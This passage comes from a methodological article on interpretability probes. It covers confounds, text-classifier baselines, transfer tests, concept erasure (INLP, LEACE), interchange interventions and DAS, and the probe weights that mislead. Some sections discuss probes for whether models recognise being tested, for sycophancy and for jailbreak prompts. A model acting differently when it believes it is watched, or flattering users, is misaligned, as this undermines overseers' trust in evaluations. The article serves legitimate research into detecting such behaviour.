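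The perfect score on MuTual adds to the doubt. Devbunova calls these prompts a proxy for conversational evaluation, but they are only opening lines of dialogues and need not contain a task or any sign of a test. A probe that labels every one of them "evaluation" has probably learned to recognise MuTual.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of harmful requests written to test models. Both probes labelled every prompt "deployment". These requests resemble ordinary messages, so a model might not recognise them as tests. But they were the only prompts from sources new to the paired probe, and it identified none of them as tests.

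Nayan and colleagues tested probes on Devbunova's data after the probes had been trained on a separate set of prompts, so they could not have learned to recognise ShareGPT. Across ten Gemma models, the probes' AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer and 0.46 to 0.60 on average over layers, far below the paired probe's near-perfect separation. A more direct check would be to test the paired probe on another collection of chat messages and on unfamiliar benchmarks, each in both formats.

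### Types of reasoning and types of benchmark

The same difficulty affects the claim that language models have distinct internal states for different kinds of reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

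Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They fitted a linear regression that predicts each activation from the question's source benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the chance level of 33.3%, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

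The fall to chance does not support so strong a conclusion. Each benchmark supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so the source is the same variable as the label under another name. If the regression used the source alone, with no penalty on its weights, it would subtract from each activation the average for its benchmark:

$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{s(i)}$$

Here $s(i)$ is the benchmark that question $i$ came from. The residuals average zero for every benchmark, and therefore for every type of reasoning. When all classes have the same average, the best linear classifier of the kind Sahoo and colleagues used does not use the activation. Accuracy would therefore also fall to chance if the network represented the three types of reasoning perfectly and did not represent format at all.

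Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal along with format. They leave to future work the more informative version, which would subtract only the effects of option count and response length. Their other checks also leave open whether the probe tracks the intended feature. With αNLI left out, all questions had four options and the probe remained near-perfect, so its accuracy does not depend on option count, but it could still rely on differences in vocabulary and subject between LogiQA and ARC. A classifier given only the option count reportedly scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, because it could score about 67% by recognising αNLI from its two options and guessing between LogiQA and ARC.

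They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which is weak evidence that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. The probe results are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need different types of reasoning within one benchmark, or questions that share a format and vocabulary.

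### Two codes for the same quantity

Better data can separate format from context, because a test question doesn't have to look like a test question. Other pairs of features cannot vary independently, because each determines the other. For example, twelve is 12 in decimal and 1100 in binary, so no dataset can contain a number that is 1100 in binary and 7 in decimal.

*Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* (Popov, Ostarek and Tenison, 2018) uses such a case to criticise a common inference in neuroscience. Researchers describe stimuli by a set of features, predict brain activity for new stimuli from those features, and conclude from accurate predictions that the brain region encodes the features. In a simulation, the 17 binary digits of the numbers from 0 to 99,999 stood in for brain activity, and the five decimal digits served as the features. Linear regressions fitted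 to 90% of the numbers predicted the binary digits of the rest from their decimal digits. The predictions scored 0.7 on average, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect identification gives 1, even though the simulated brain region used no decimal digits.

Probes work in the opposite direction, from activations to features, and there the error can be even more convincing. Suppose a network stores each of these numbers as binary digits $b_0, \ldots, b_{16}$. The number itself is a weighted sum of them,

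$$N = \sum_{i=0}^{16} 2^i b_i$$

so a linear probe can compute it exactly. The first of the five decimal digits is $N/10{,}000$ rounded down. A probe that computes $N/10{,}000$ and subtracts a constant therefore predicts this digit with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, although the network stores no decimal digits. For the last decimal digit, the $R^2$ of the best linear probe is only about 0.03, because almost all it can use is whether the number is odd. A researcher who probed only for the first digit would seem to have found a decimal code, and only the failure on the last digit would raise doubts.

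Popov and colleagues likewise found systematic errors in their models' predictions despite good overall scores. They recommend comparing feature sets from competing theories and checking how close the best one comes to the highest achievable accuracy. In the network above, linear probes would recover all 17 binary digits perfectly, which favours the binary code over the decimal one, but the comparison covers only the codes that someone has thought to try.

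If the network gave each number an arbitrary pattern of activations, unrelated to its digits, a probe could not predict the digits of numbers it had never seen. Successful decoding of new numbers therefore shows a systematic relation between activations and decimal digits, but it does not show that the network computes with those digits.

### Crossed and matched prompts

In a crossed design, every value of the label occurs with every value of the suspected confound. If a probe succeeds in all the combinations, that confound alone cannot explain its success. Properties that the researcher did not cross with the label remain possible explanations, as ShareGPT does for Devbunova's paired probe.

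An alternative that takes less work is to write matched pairs of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 such pairs. Each pair presents the same task once as a request for help and once as part of a test, with style, length and topic matched. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching excludes the task as a confound, but the words that announce the test still differ within every pair, and the probe may respond to those words.

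Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much these words affect a probe's direction. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting deployment, all around identical task text. For each of the 36 combinations, Noël computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37.

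The correlation between model size and the probes' evaluation-awareness score also depended on the wording, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94 across four Qwen2.5 models. Noël does not deny that models represent being tested. It is better to use many wordings and report the score for each, since adding tasks under one wording barely helps.

### Rival labels and raw text

A rival-label probe learns to predict the suspected confound instead of the intended feature. Sahoo and colleagues trained one to predict the source benchmark, and it also scored 100%. They recommend reporting such a score whenever the data come from several sources. Equal scores suggest that the data may not distinguish the two labels. Unequal scores are harder to interpret, because a network may encode both properties but make one easier to read. The most informative examples are those where the labels disagree, such as Devbunova's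 rewritten messages, because they show which label the original probe's answers match.

Comparing a probe with a classifier trained on the raw text also shows how well surface cues predict the label. These classifiers usually use counts of words and short phrases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it does better than such a classifier.

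Noël applied this kind of test to 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness use to score their probes. Word counts separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Any direction that tracks the format of these prompts would therefore score well.

The usual scoring method adds to the problem because it uses the layer where the AUROC is furthest above or below 0.5, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. When Noël built directions from randomly flipped labels, their scores reached 70–116% of the published scores for the four models examined.

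How much a probe outperforms a classifier trained on the raw text varies widely between features. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a text classifier came within 0.01–0.03 AUROC of the probe on a Gemma model and within 0.03–0.08 on a Llama model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers using only word patterns scored 0.90–0.98 on toxic language and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. They did worse on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" reverses the meaning of its words. When a text classifier nearly matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no longer a reason to think that the network computes the feature. This does not prove that the probe relies on surface cues, since the network may compute toxicity even when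 the words also reveal it.

When a probe clearly outperforms the text classifier, the result is more informative if the surface cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities a query requires and includes 220 queries with deliberately deceptive wording. The probes were right on 79% of these, compared with about 62% for classifiers using single words, short phrases or sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning). The probes therefore can't be using only the cues available to those classifiers, though they may use subtler cues in the wording.

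The text classifier also needs access to the same text as the network. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes for a model's decision whether to act. Before the model reasoned, the probes did only slightly better than a classifier on the input text, but afterwards they did much better. The paper infers that the model comes to represent information about the decision during reasoning. But the later activations can also carry information from the reasoning the model has written, which may state the decision outright. A classifier trained on both the prompt and the written reasoning would test whether this explains the probes' later advantage.

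### Transfer to new data

A transfer test applies a trained probe, without further training, to data from another source. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests this way. Accuracy was above 98% on data from the original source and fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets, in some cases to nearly zero. Accuracy near zero means the probe mislabeled almost every example, which can happen when a confound is associated with the opposite label in the new data.

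A probe that fails in this way does not detect the feature reliably, but the network may still encode the feature. In the example with $f$ and $3c$, the network encodes the intended feature perfectly, yet the probe fails completely whenever the confound disagrees with it. Training a new probe on data where the feature and the confound vary independently would recover $f$.

A probe's success on a second dataset rules out only confounds that change between the datasets. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with prompts from the collection whose classes Noël later separated by word counts. They then tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8% in the hardest version, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. They concluded that the representation does not depend on format. However, two of the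 three alterations put the same fixed passage in front of every prompt, which left the differences in wording between the classes intact. A probe that relied on those differences could also have passed the test.

*Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* used recordings of nerve cells in crows during trials that presented a number of items either one after another or all at once. A linear classifier trained on the one-after-another trials identified the number in 43.1% of new trials of that kind and 42.8% of the all-at-once trials, compared with 25% by chance. Transfer in the other direction worked equally well. The classifiers therefore did not depend on cues specific to one format, although the result concerns only 37 cells that the researchers had selected for responding to number in both.

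## Whether the network uses the information a probe finds

A probe that tracks the intended feature may still detect information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a property useless for a task and then probed for it, showing how easily this can happen.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One network was trained on the 69,652 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, out of about 393,000, in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense could not help this network with the task, because it was the same in every training sentence. A second network was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences from each network's representations. For one recurrent design, they were 82.8% accurate on the past-tense network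 and 82.9% accurate on the ordinary one, where chance was 50%. Similar experiments with singular subjects and singular objects gave gaps of less than one percentage point. The probes had a hidden layer, so they were not linear.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, still above chance and nearly the same for both networks. In another experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

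Such a property might still influence the network's answers, so researchers test for use with interventions.

### Removing information by repeated projection

The simplest way to remove a feature is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The probe now gives every input the same score, but a new probe can often find the label along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear classifier, project out its directions, and repeat this on the result until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. They call this method *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). On word vectors labelled by gender bias, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear classifier still scored 85.0%.

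Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. Amnesic probing removes a property from the activations, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much performance drops. One control removes the same number of random directions, to measure the damage any removal of that size would do. A second control gives the property back as an extra input and retrains the part of the network after the removal. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

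The table shows the results for BERT's final layer. All values are percentages except the number of directions. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
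| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, yet removing them did not lower the network's accuracy. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered it by 28 points more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

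Elazar and colleagues' evidence that grammatical relations are important for word prediction is much weaker than it looks. Accuracy fell by 87 points after INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of an activation in this version of BERT, but removing 738 random directions lowered it almost as much. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%.

### Erasing linear information in one step

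INLP removes more than it needs to. Equal class averages are enough to defeat a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, as with Sahoo and colleagues' residuals. *LEACE* (2023) proves that they are also necessary, and derives the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal:

$$r(h) = h - M^{+} P M\,(h - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The matrix $M$ rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, and $P$ keeps only the directions in which the rescaled activations correlate with the label. $M^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $h$.

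LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly decodable. Removal did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP. INLP's earlier peak may reflect how much it removes, because when Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of random removal from the effect of INLP, they also found the largest effect at layer 11. Both LEACE and this adjusted INLP result place the strongest effect late in the network, whereas the older argument from probe accuracy placed part-of-speech processing early.

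A simpler method, mean projection, removes only the directions that separate the class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the remaining information less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Removing random directions did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, but never more than mean projection or LEACE.

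Making the class averages equal does not remove all information about the class. Suppose that along some direction, every activation in class A is 0, while 90% of those in class B are 1 and the rest are −9. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. Yet the rule "above 0.5 means B" is right 95% of the time if the classes are equally common, and a later layer could apply such a rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that AUROC can show that a linear score is informative even when the group averages are equal.

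### Replacing information

Instead of removing a feature, a researcher can give it a different value with an interchange intervention. To test a probe's direction $w$, the researcher takes the activation $h_b$ on a base input and replaces its component along $w$ with that of $h_s$, the activation on a source input:

$$h_b' = h_b + \frac{(h_s - h_b)^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Suppose the base question is where the author of *Frankenstein* was born, and the source question is where the author of *Ulysses* was born. Identifying an author takes more than one direction, so the researcher swaps the whole subspace that the probe reads. If the answer changes from "London" to "Dublin", that subspace carries information that can change the output. Barez and colleagues explain that such a swap tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, whereas amnesic probing tests the effect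 of removing it.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) chooses the subspace by the effect of the swaps instead of by decoding accuracy. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as "the network identifies the author and then looks up the birthplace". The hypothesis predicts what every swap should do: a *Frankenstein* question that receives the author from a *Ulysses* question should produce "Dublin". DAS then performs the swap

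$$h_b' = h_b + R^\top D R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

on many pairs of questions. $R$ rotates the activation space, and $D$ keeps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the predicted answers more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The usual score is the share of new pairs for which the swap produces the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) and a probe optimise different things, so they can find different directions. A high DAS score does not guarantee that the network normally works in the hypothesised way, because the search may find a subspace that produces the right answers through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The standard for judging whether the network works that way is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on the network with interventions on a simpler algorithm.

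### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention is a fair test of a feature only if it fully removes or changes that feature (*completeness*) and leaves other information alone (*selectivity*, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name). In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both with *validation probes*, which they trained on separate data from the probes that guided the interventions.

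For an intervention that should change a feature to a new value, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

where $\hat{P}$ contains the probabilities that the validation probe gives to each value after the intervention, and $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For removal, $P^*$ gives every value the same probability, and a scaling factor keeps the score between 0 and 1. Selectivity measures in a similar way how little the probe's predictions for another property change. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either of them is low.

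Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where it must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target feature was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). The table gives the final-layer scores for each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
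|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (linear change of value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three non-linear changes of value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of removing the component they use. The non-linear methods change the activation along the gradient of a non-linear probe until the probe predicts the new value. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer. More reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's verb predictions more.

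The low completeness of the removal methods does not prove that they leave the feature in place. Suppose that after removal, a validation probe predicts "singular" with 99% confidence for every sentence. Its predictions no longer depend on the subject, but its completeness score is only 0.02, because the target confidence is 50%. Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation. No English sentence has a subject without number, so an activation with number removed is unlike anything in the validation probe's training data. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, so they cannot reveal damage to anything else. All the results also come from one model and one task.

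### When a drop comes from collateral damage

A drop in performance after a feature is removed is evidence that the network used the feature only if losing that feature caused the drop. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, describes a case in which removal damages a classifier that never used the feature. The classifier predicts a person's profession from an activation with two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender, and it ignores the gender coordinate. Profession and gender are correlated in the data, so a probe for gender also gives some weight to profession, and removing what the probe finds removes some of the information the classifier uses.

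Some numbers show what goes wrong. Let the activation be $(p, g)$, where $p$ is positive for one profession and negative for the other, and $g$ is 3 for women and −3 for men. Suppose the probe learns the direction $(1, 2)$. Projecting it out has the following effect on two people with the same profession:

$$(1, 3) \to (-0.4,\ 0.2) \qquad (1, -3) \to (2,\ -1)$$

The classifier still uses only the first coordinate, but it now assigns the woman to the wrong profession. Its accuracy drops, and under amnesic probing this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had been using gender.

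Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would reliably catch the mistake. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, removing one random direction does little harm, so the drop would look specific to gender. Restoring the gender label and retraining the classifier would bring back its full accuracy, because the label and the projected activation together determine $p$. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their second control can miss the loss of unrelated information.

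Kumar and colleagues prove that further rounds of INLP cannot undo the damage from the first and can eventually destroy the whole activation. In their experiments on four datasets, removal took away more of the information needed for the main task when that information was more strongly correlated with the unwanted feature. Even a better eraser would have to change the profession coordinate to make gender unpredictable, because profession itself helps to predict gender in these data. Testing on data where profession and gender vary independently would avoid this problem.

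The choice of erasure method also affects how large the measured effect is. *LEACE* describes *concept scrubbing*, which erases a feature at every layer in turn so that later layers cannot easily rebuild it. Scrubbing part of speech from Meta's language model LLaMA 7B with the paper's own eraser raised prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, which also removes all the linear information but ignores correlations between the activation's dimensions, raised the loss to 3.24. A researcher who used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

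Davies and Khakzar warn that more powerful interventions may cause more collateral damage. A researcher who switches to a stronger method after a weak result may therefore get a larger effect because of that damage.

### When removal changes nothing

A null result is just as hard to interpret, because the feature may have survived in another form. In *Null It Out*, for example, a non-linear classifier could still recover gender. Later layers may also restore what the researcher removed. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT's layers one at a time and trained new probes on the layers that followed. With all words visible, erasing it from any of the first seven layers lowered these probes' scores by only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers could have recovered the tags from non-linear traces or recomputed them from the words.

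The network may also have used the feature in an earlier layer. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did not hurt its performance, but removing it from the middle layers did when BERT had to predict masked words. The final-layer result therefore doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

Even completely removing the information can have no effect if something else produces the same output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example of what philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

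The same thing can happen in a network if a unit $B$ responds to two others up to a limit:

$$B = \min(1,\ A_1 + A_2)$$

If $A_1$ and $A_2$ both equal 1, setting only one of them to 0 leaves $B$ at 1. A researcher can see the effect by setting both to 0, or by starting from an input where both are 0 and setting one to 1. Mueller recommends both kinds of test because trying every combination quickly becomes impossible, with more than a million subsets for just twenty components.

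In the *Frankenstein* example, the network might look up Mary Shelley's birthplace and also associate the book directly with London. Removing her name would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the lookup was working. Questions about obscure books would be a better test because the network has no direct association for them.

Sometimes a second cause acts only when the first is missing, which philosophers call *preemption*. For example, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not broken it first. Language models contain "backup" attention heads that take over when a researcher ablates the main heads for a task. Researchers can find the backups by ablating the main heads first. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination, partly because the effects of several causes in a network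 often add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect.

Mueller leaves open how far these problems affect concept erasure, which edits a whole activation rather than one component. A linear eraser removes all linear copies of a concept within the activation it edits, because it removes every direction that correlates with the label. It misses copies that are non-linear or at positions the researcher did not edit.

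### Undisclosed assumptions

Every conclusion from an intervention depends on conditions that the measured effect does not establish. Economists call these *identification assumptions* and normally state them when they make causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should do the same, and that many instead present a good score as proof of the causal claim.

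They examined ten well-known papers on interpretability, including Canby and colleagues'. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight fully or partly treated a score, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. The other two were about how such methods fail.

Lin and Liu say they cannot tell from this sample how common the problem is, because they chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. They then had two people code 30 papers, and again found none with a dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text had such a section. Lin and Liu counted between 19 and 26 papers that substitute a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

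Lin and Liu name three assumptions behind swaps between inputs: the chosen components include every causal route to the behaviour, the swap does not activate a normally dormant route, and the output measure captures the behaviour. They add that for methods such as DAS, the search must also find a real correspondence with the hypothesised algorithm rather than a statistical accident.

They also name three assumptions for probing combined with ablation:

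- **Causal locality:** the relevant information is concentrated in the neurons or small subspace that the researcher ablates. Ablating larger sets of components can test this.
- **Intervention completeness:** the ablation removes all of the feature. New probes, including non-linear ones, can look for what remains in the same layer and in later ones.
- **Behavioural sufficiency:** the change in behaviour reflects the loss of that feature. Kumar and colleagues' classifier violates this assumption, and a test on data without the correlation between gender and profession could expose the violation.

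## Why a probe's direction can differ from the direction the network uses

Many interventions change an activation along a probe's direction. If the output stays the same, the network may not use the feature, or the probe's direction may be the wrong one to change. Training gives a probe the weights that best predict the label. Those weights may not match the direction in which the network stores the feature, and later layers may read the feature along a third direction.

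### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

$$x_1 = s + n \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ is the feature and $n$ is unrelated variation, or noise. The best linear probe for $s$ computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Its two weights, $(1, -1)$, are equally large, although $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $s$. The second weight only cancels the noise in $x_1$. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of where the network stores the feature would wrongly include $x_2$.

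Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that neuroscientists make the same mistake with brain recordings. A surgeon who used classifier weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place. In one of the paper's examples, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first because the noise in the two channels is correlated.

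They distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from an *activation pattern*, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a probe with a single output and weights $w$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of $a$ is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's output. In the example, $x_1$ covaries with $s$ and $x_2$ does not, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$.

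When a probe is fitted by ordinary least squares, each coordinate's covariance with the probe's output equals its covariance with the label. A researcher can therefore find the pattern's direction without fitting a probe, by measuring each coordinate's covariance with the label. If the label has two classes, this direction is the difference between the class averages.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distracting signal partly overlapped the signal of interest. The weights of an unregularised logistic classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, while the corrected patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

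An activation pattern still only measures correlation. It includes any coordinate that varies with the label because of a confound, and it doesn't show how later layers use the activation. In the two-coordinate example, a later layer might itself compute $x_1 - x_2$ to remove the noise, and the probe's weights would then match the network's own.

Neither the filter, $(1, -1)$, nor the pattern, $(1, 0)$, is the right direction for every network, because the effect of an interchange intervention depends on what later layers read. Swapping the component along $(1, -1)$ from a source input into a base input adds half the difference in $s$ to $x_1$ and subtracts the other half from $x_2$. A later layer that computes $x_1 - x_2$ then gets exactly the source's value of $s$, but a layer that reads only $x_1$ gets half the change. Swapping along $(1, 0)$ replaces $x_1$ completely. The layer that reads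 only $x_1$ then responds as it would to the source input, but the layer that computes $x_1 - x_2$ gets the source's $s$ plus the difference in noise between the two inputs.

### How regression inflates quiet directions

*Pretty Linear Liars*, by Emneby, Yocum and Allen, derives another reason why a probe's direction can mislead. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an unregularised regression can put most of its weight on directions where they hardly vary.

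The derivation uses principal components, a rotated set of coordinates that are uncorrelated with each other across the data. After subtracting the averages from the activations and labels, the regression splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. If $z_j$ is the coordinate's value on example $j$ and $f_j$ is the label, the probe's weight $w$ on that coordinate minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

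The second term is a penalty on large weights. A regression with this penalty is called *ridge regression*, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing through by $N$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/N}$$

Suppose the label has variance 1. One direction has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the label, and a second has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The first direction accounts for 25% of the label's variance and the second for 1%. But without a penalty, the probe gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so its direction is almost 89° from the first. With $\lambda/N = 0.1$, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the angle falls to about 2°.

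The small covariance can come from chance alone. Along a direction unrelated to the label, the covariance in a sample of $N$ examples is typically about $\sigma_z \sigma_f / \sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the label. Dividing by the variance gives a weight of about

$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z \sqrt{N}}$$

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter. The ridge penalty prevents this because the denominator can never fall below $\lambda/N$.

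Large weights also make a probe a poor guide for steering, which means changing an activation to change the output. The smallest change that raises a probe's reading by $\delta$ is $\delta w / \|w\|^2$. If the probe has a weight of 10 on a low-variance direction, a change of about $\delta/10$ along it raises the reading by $\delta$, and later layers may hardly respond to so small a change.

### Tests on belief states and birth years

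To test whether an intervention works, researchers need to know what the output should become. Emneby and colleagues used a small transformer trained for *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Its training data came from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. This one, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens.

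An observer who sees only the tokens cannot be sure of the current state, but can calculate the probability of each one. These probabilities are the *belief state*, a purely mathematical use of the word "belief". After each new token $x$, Bayes' rule updates the belief state $b$ to

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $b$ is a row of three probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves from state $i$ to state $j$, given that it starts in state $i$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal.

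Shai and colleagues trained the transformer only to predict the next token. A linear regression from its 64-dimensional activations to the belief states still recovered the fractal, including on held-out data. When they shuffled the belief states among the activations, the regression predicted roughly the centre of the triangle every time, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations. They noted that they did not directly test whether the network uses these representations to update beliefs.

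Emneby and colleagues recorded the trained network's last activation for all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens and weighted each by its probability. Because the data included every sequence, sampling error could not affect the probes. They then used each probe to move the network's belief state towards chosen targets and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the correct ones for each target. They also ran distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses a subspace by the effects of swapping activations within it.

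The second test used birth years in Llama-2-7B. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already found directions that change the birth years Llama 2 models give. Their regression method favours directions that covary strongly with the model's answer. Increasing an activation along one such direction changed the answer for Karl Popper from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and then 1968. Since such directions exist, if a probe's direction fails to change the answer, that suggests a problem with the probe.

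Emneby and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 8,000 names, using each person's true birth year as the label. Each prompt ended with "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. They swapped the component along a probe's direction between two people's activations and measured how far the model's average predicted decade was from the decade of the person whose component it had received.

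The table compares three directions or subspaces for each network. "Ridge" is the probe with the lowest intervention loss among those fitted with about a dozen different penalties. The probe loss and intervention loss are both mean squared errors, so lower is better. For DAS, the probe loss is that of a linear regression fitted to its subspace.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
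|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-state transformer | Unregularised | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Belief-state transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Belief-state transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
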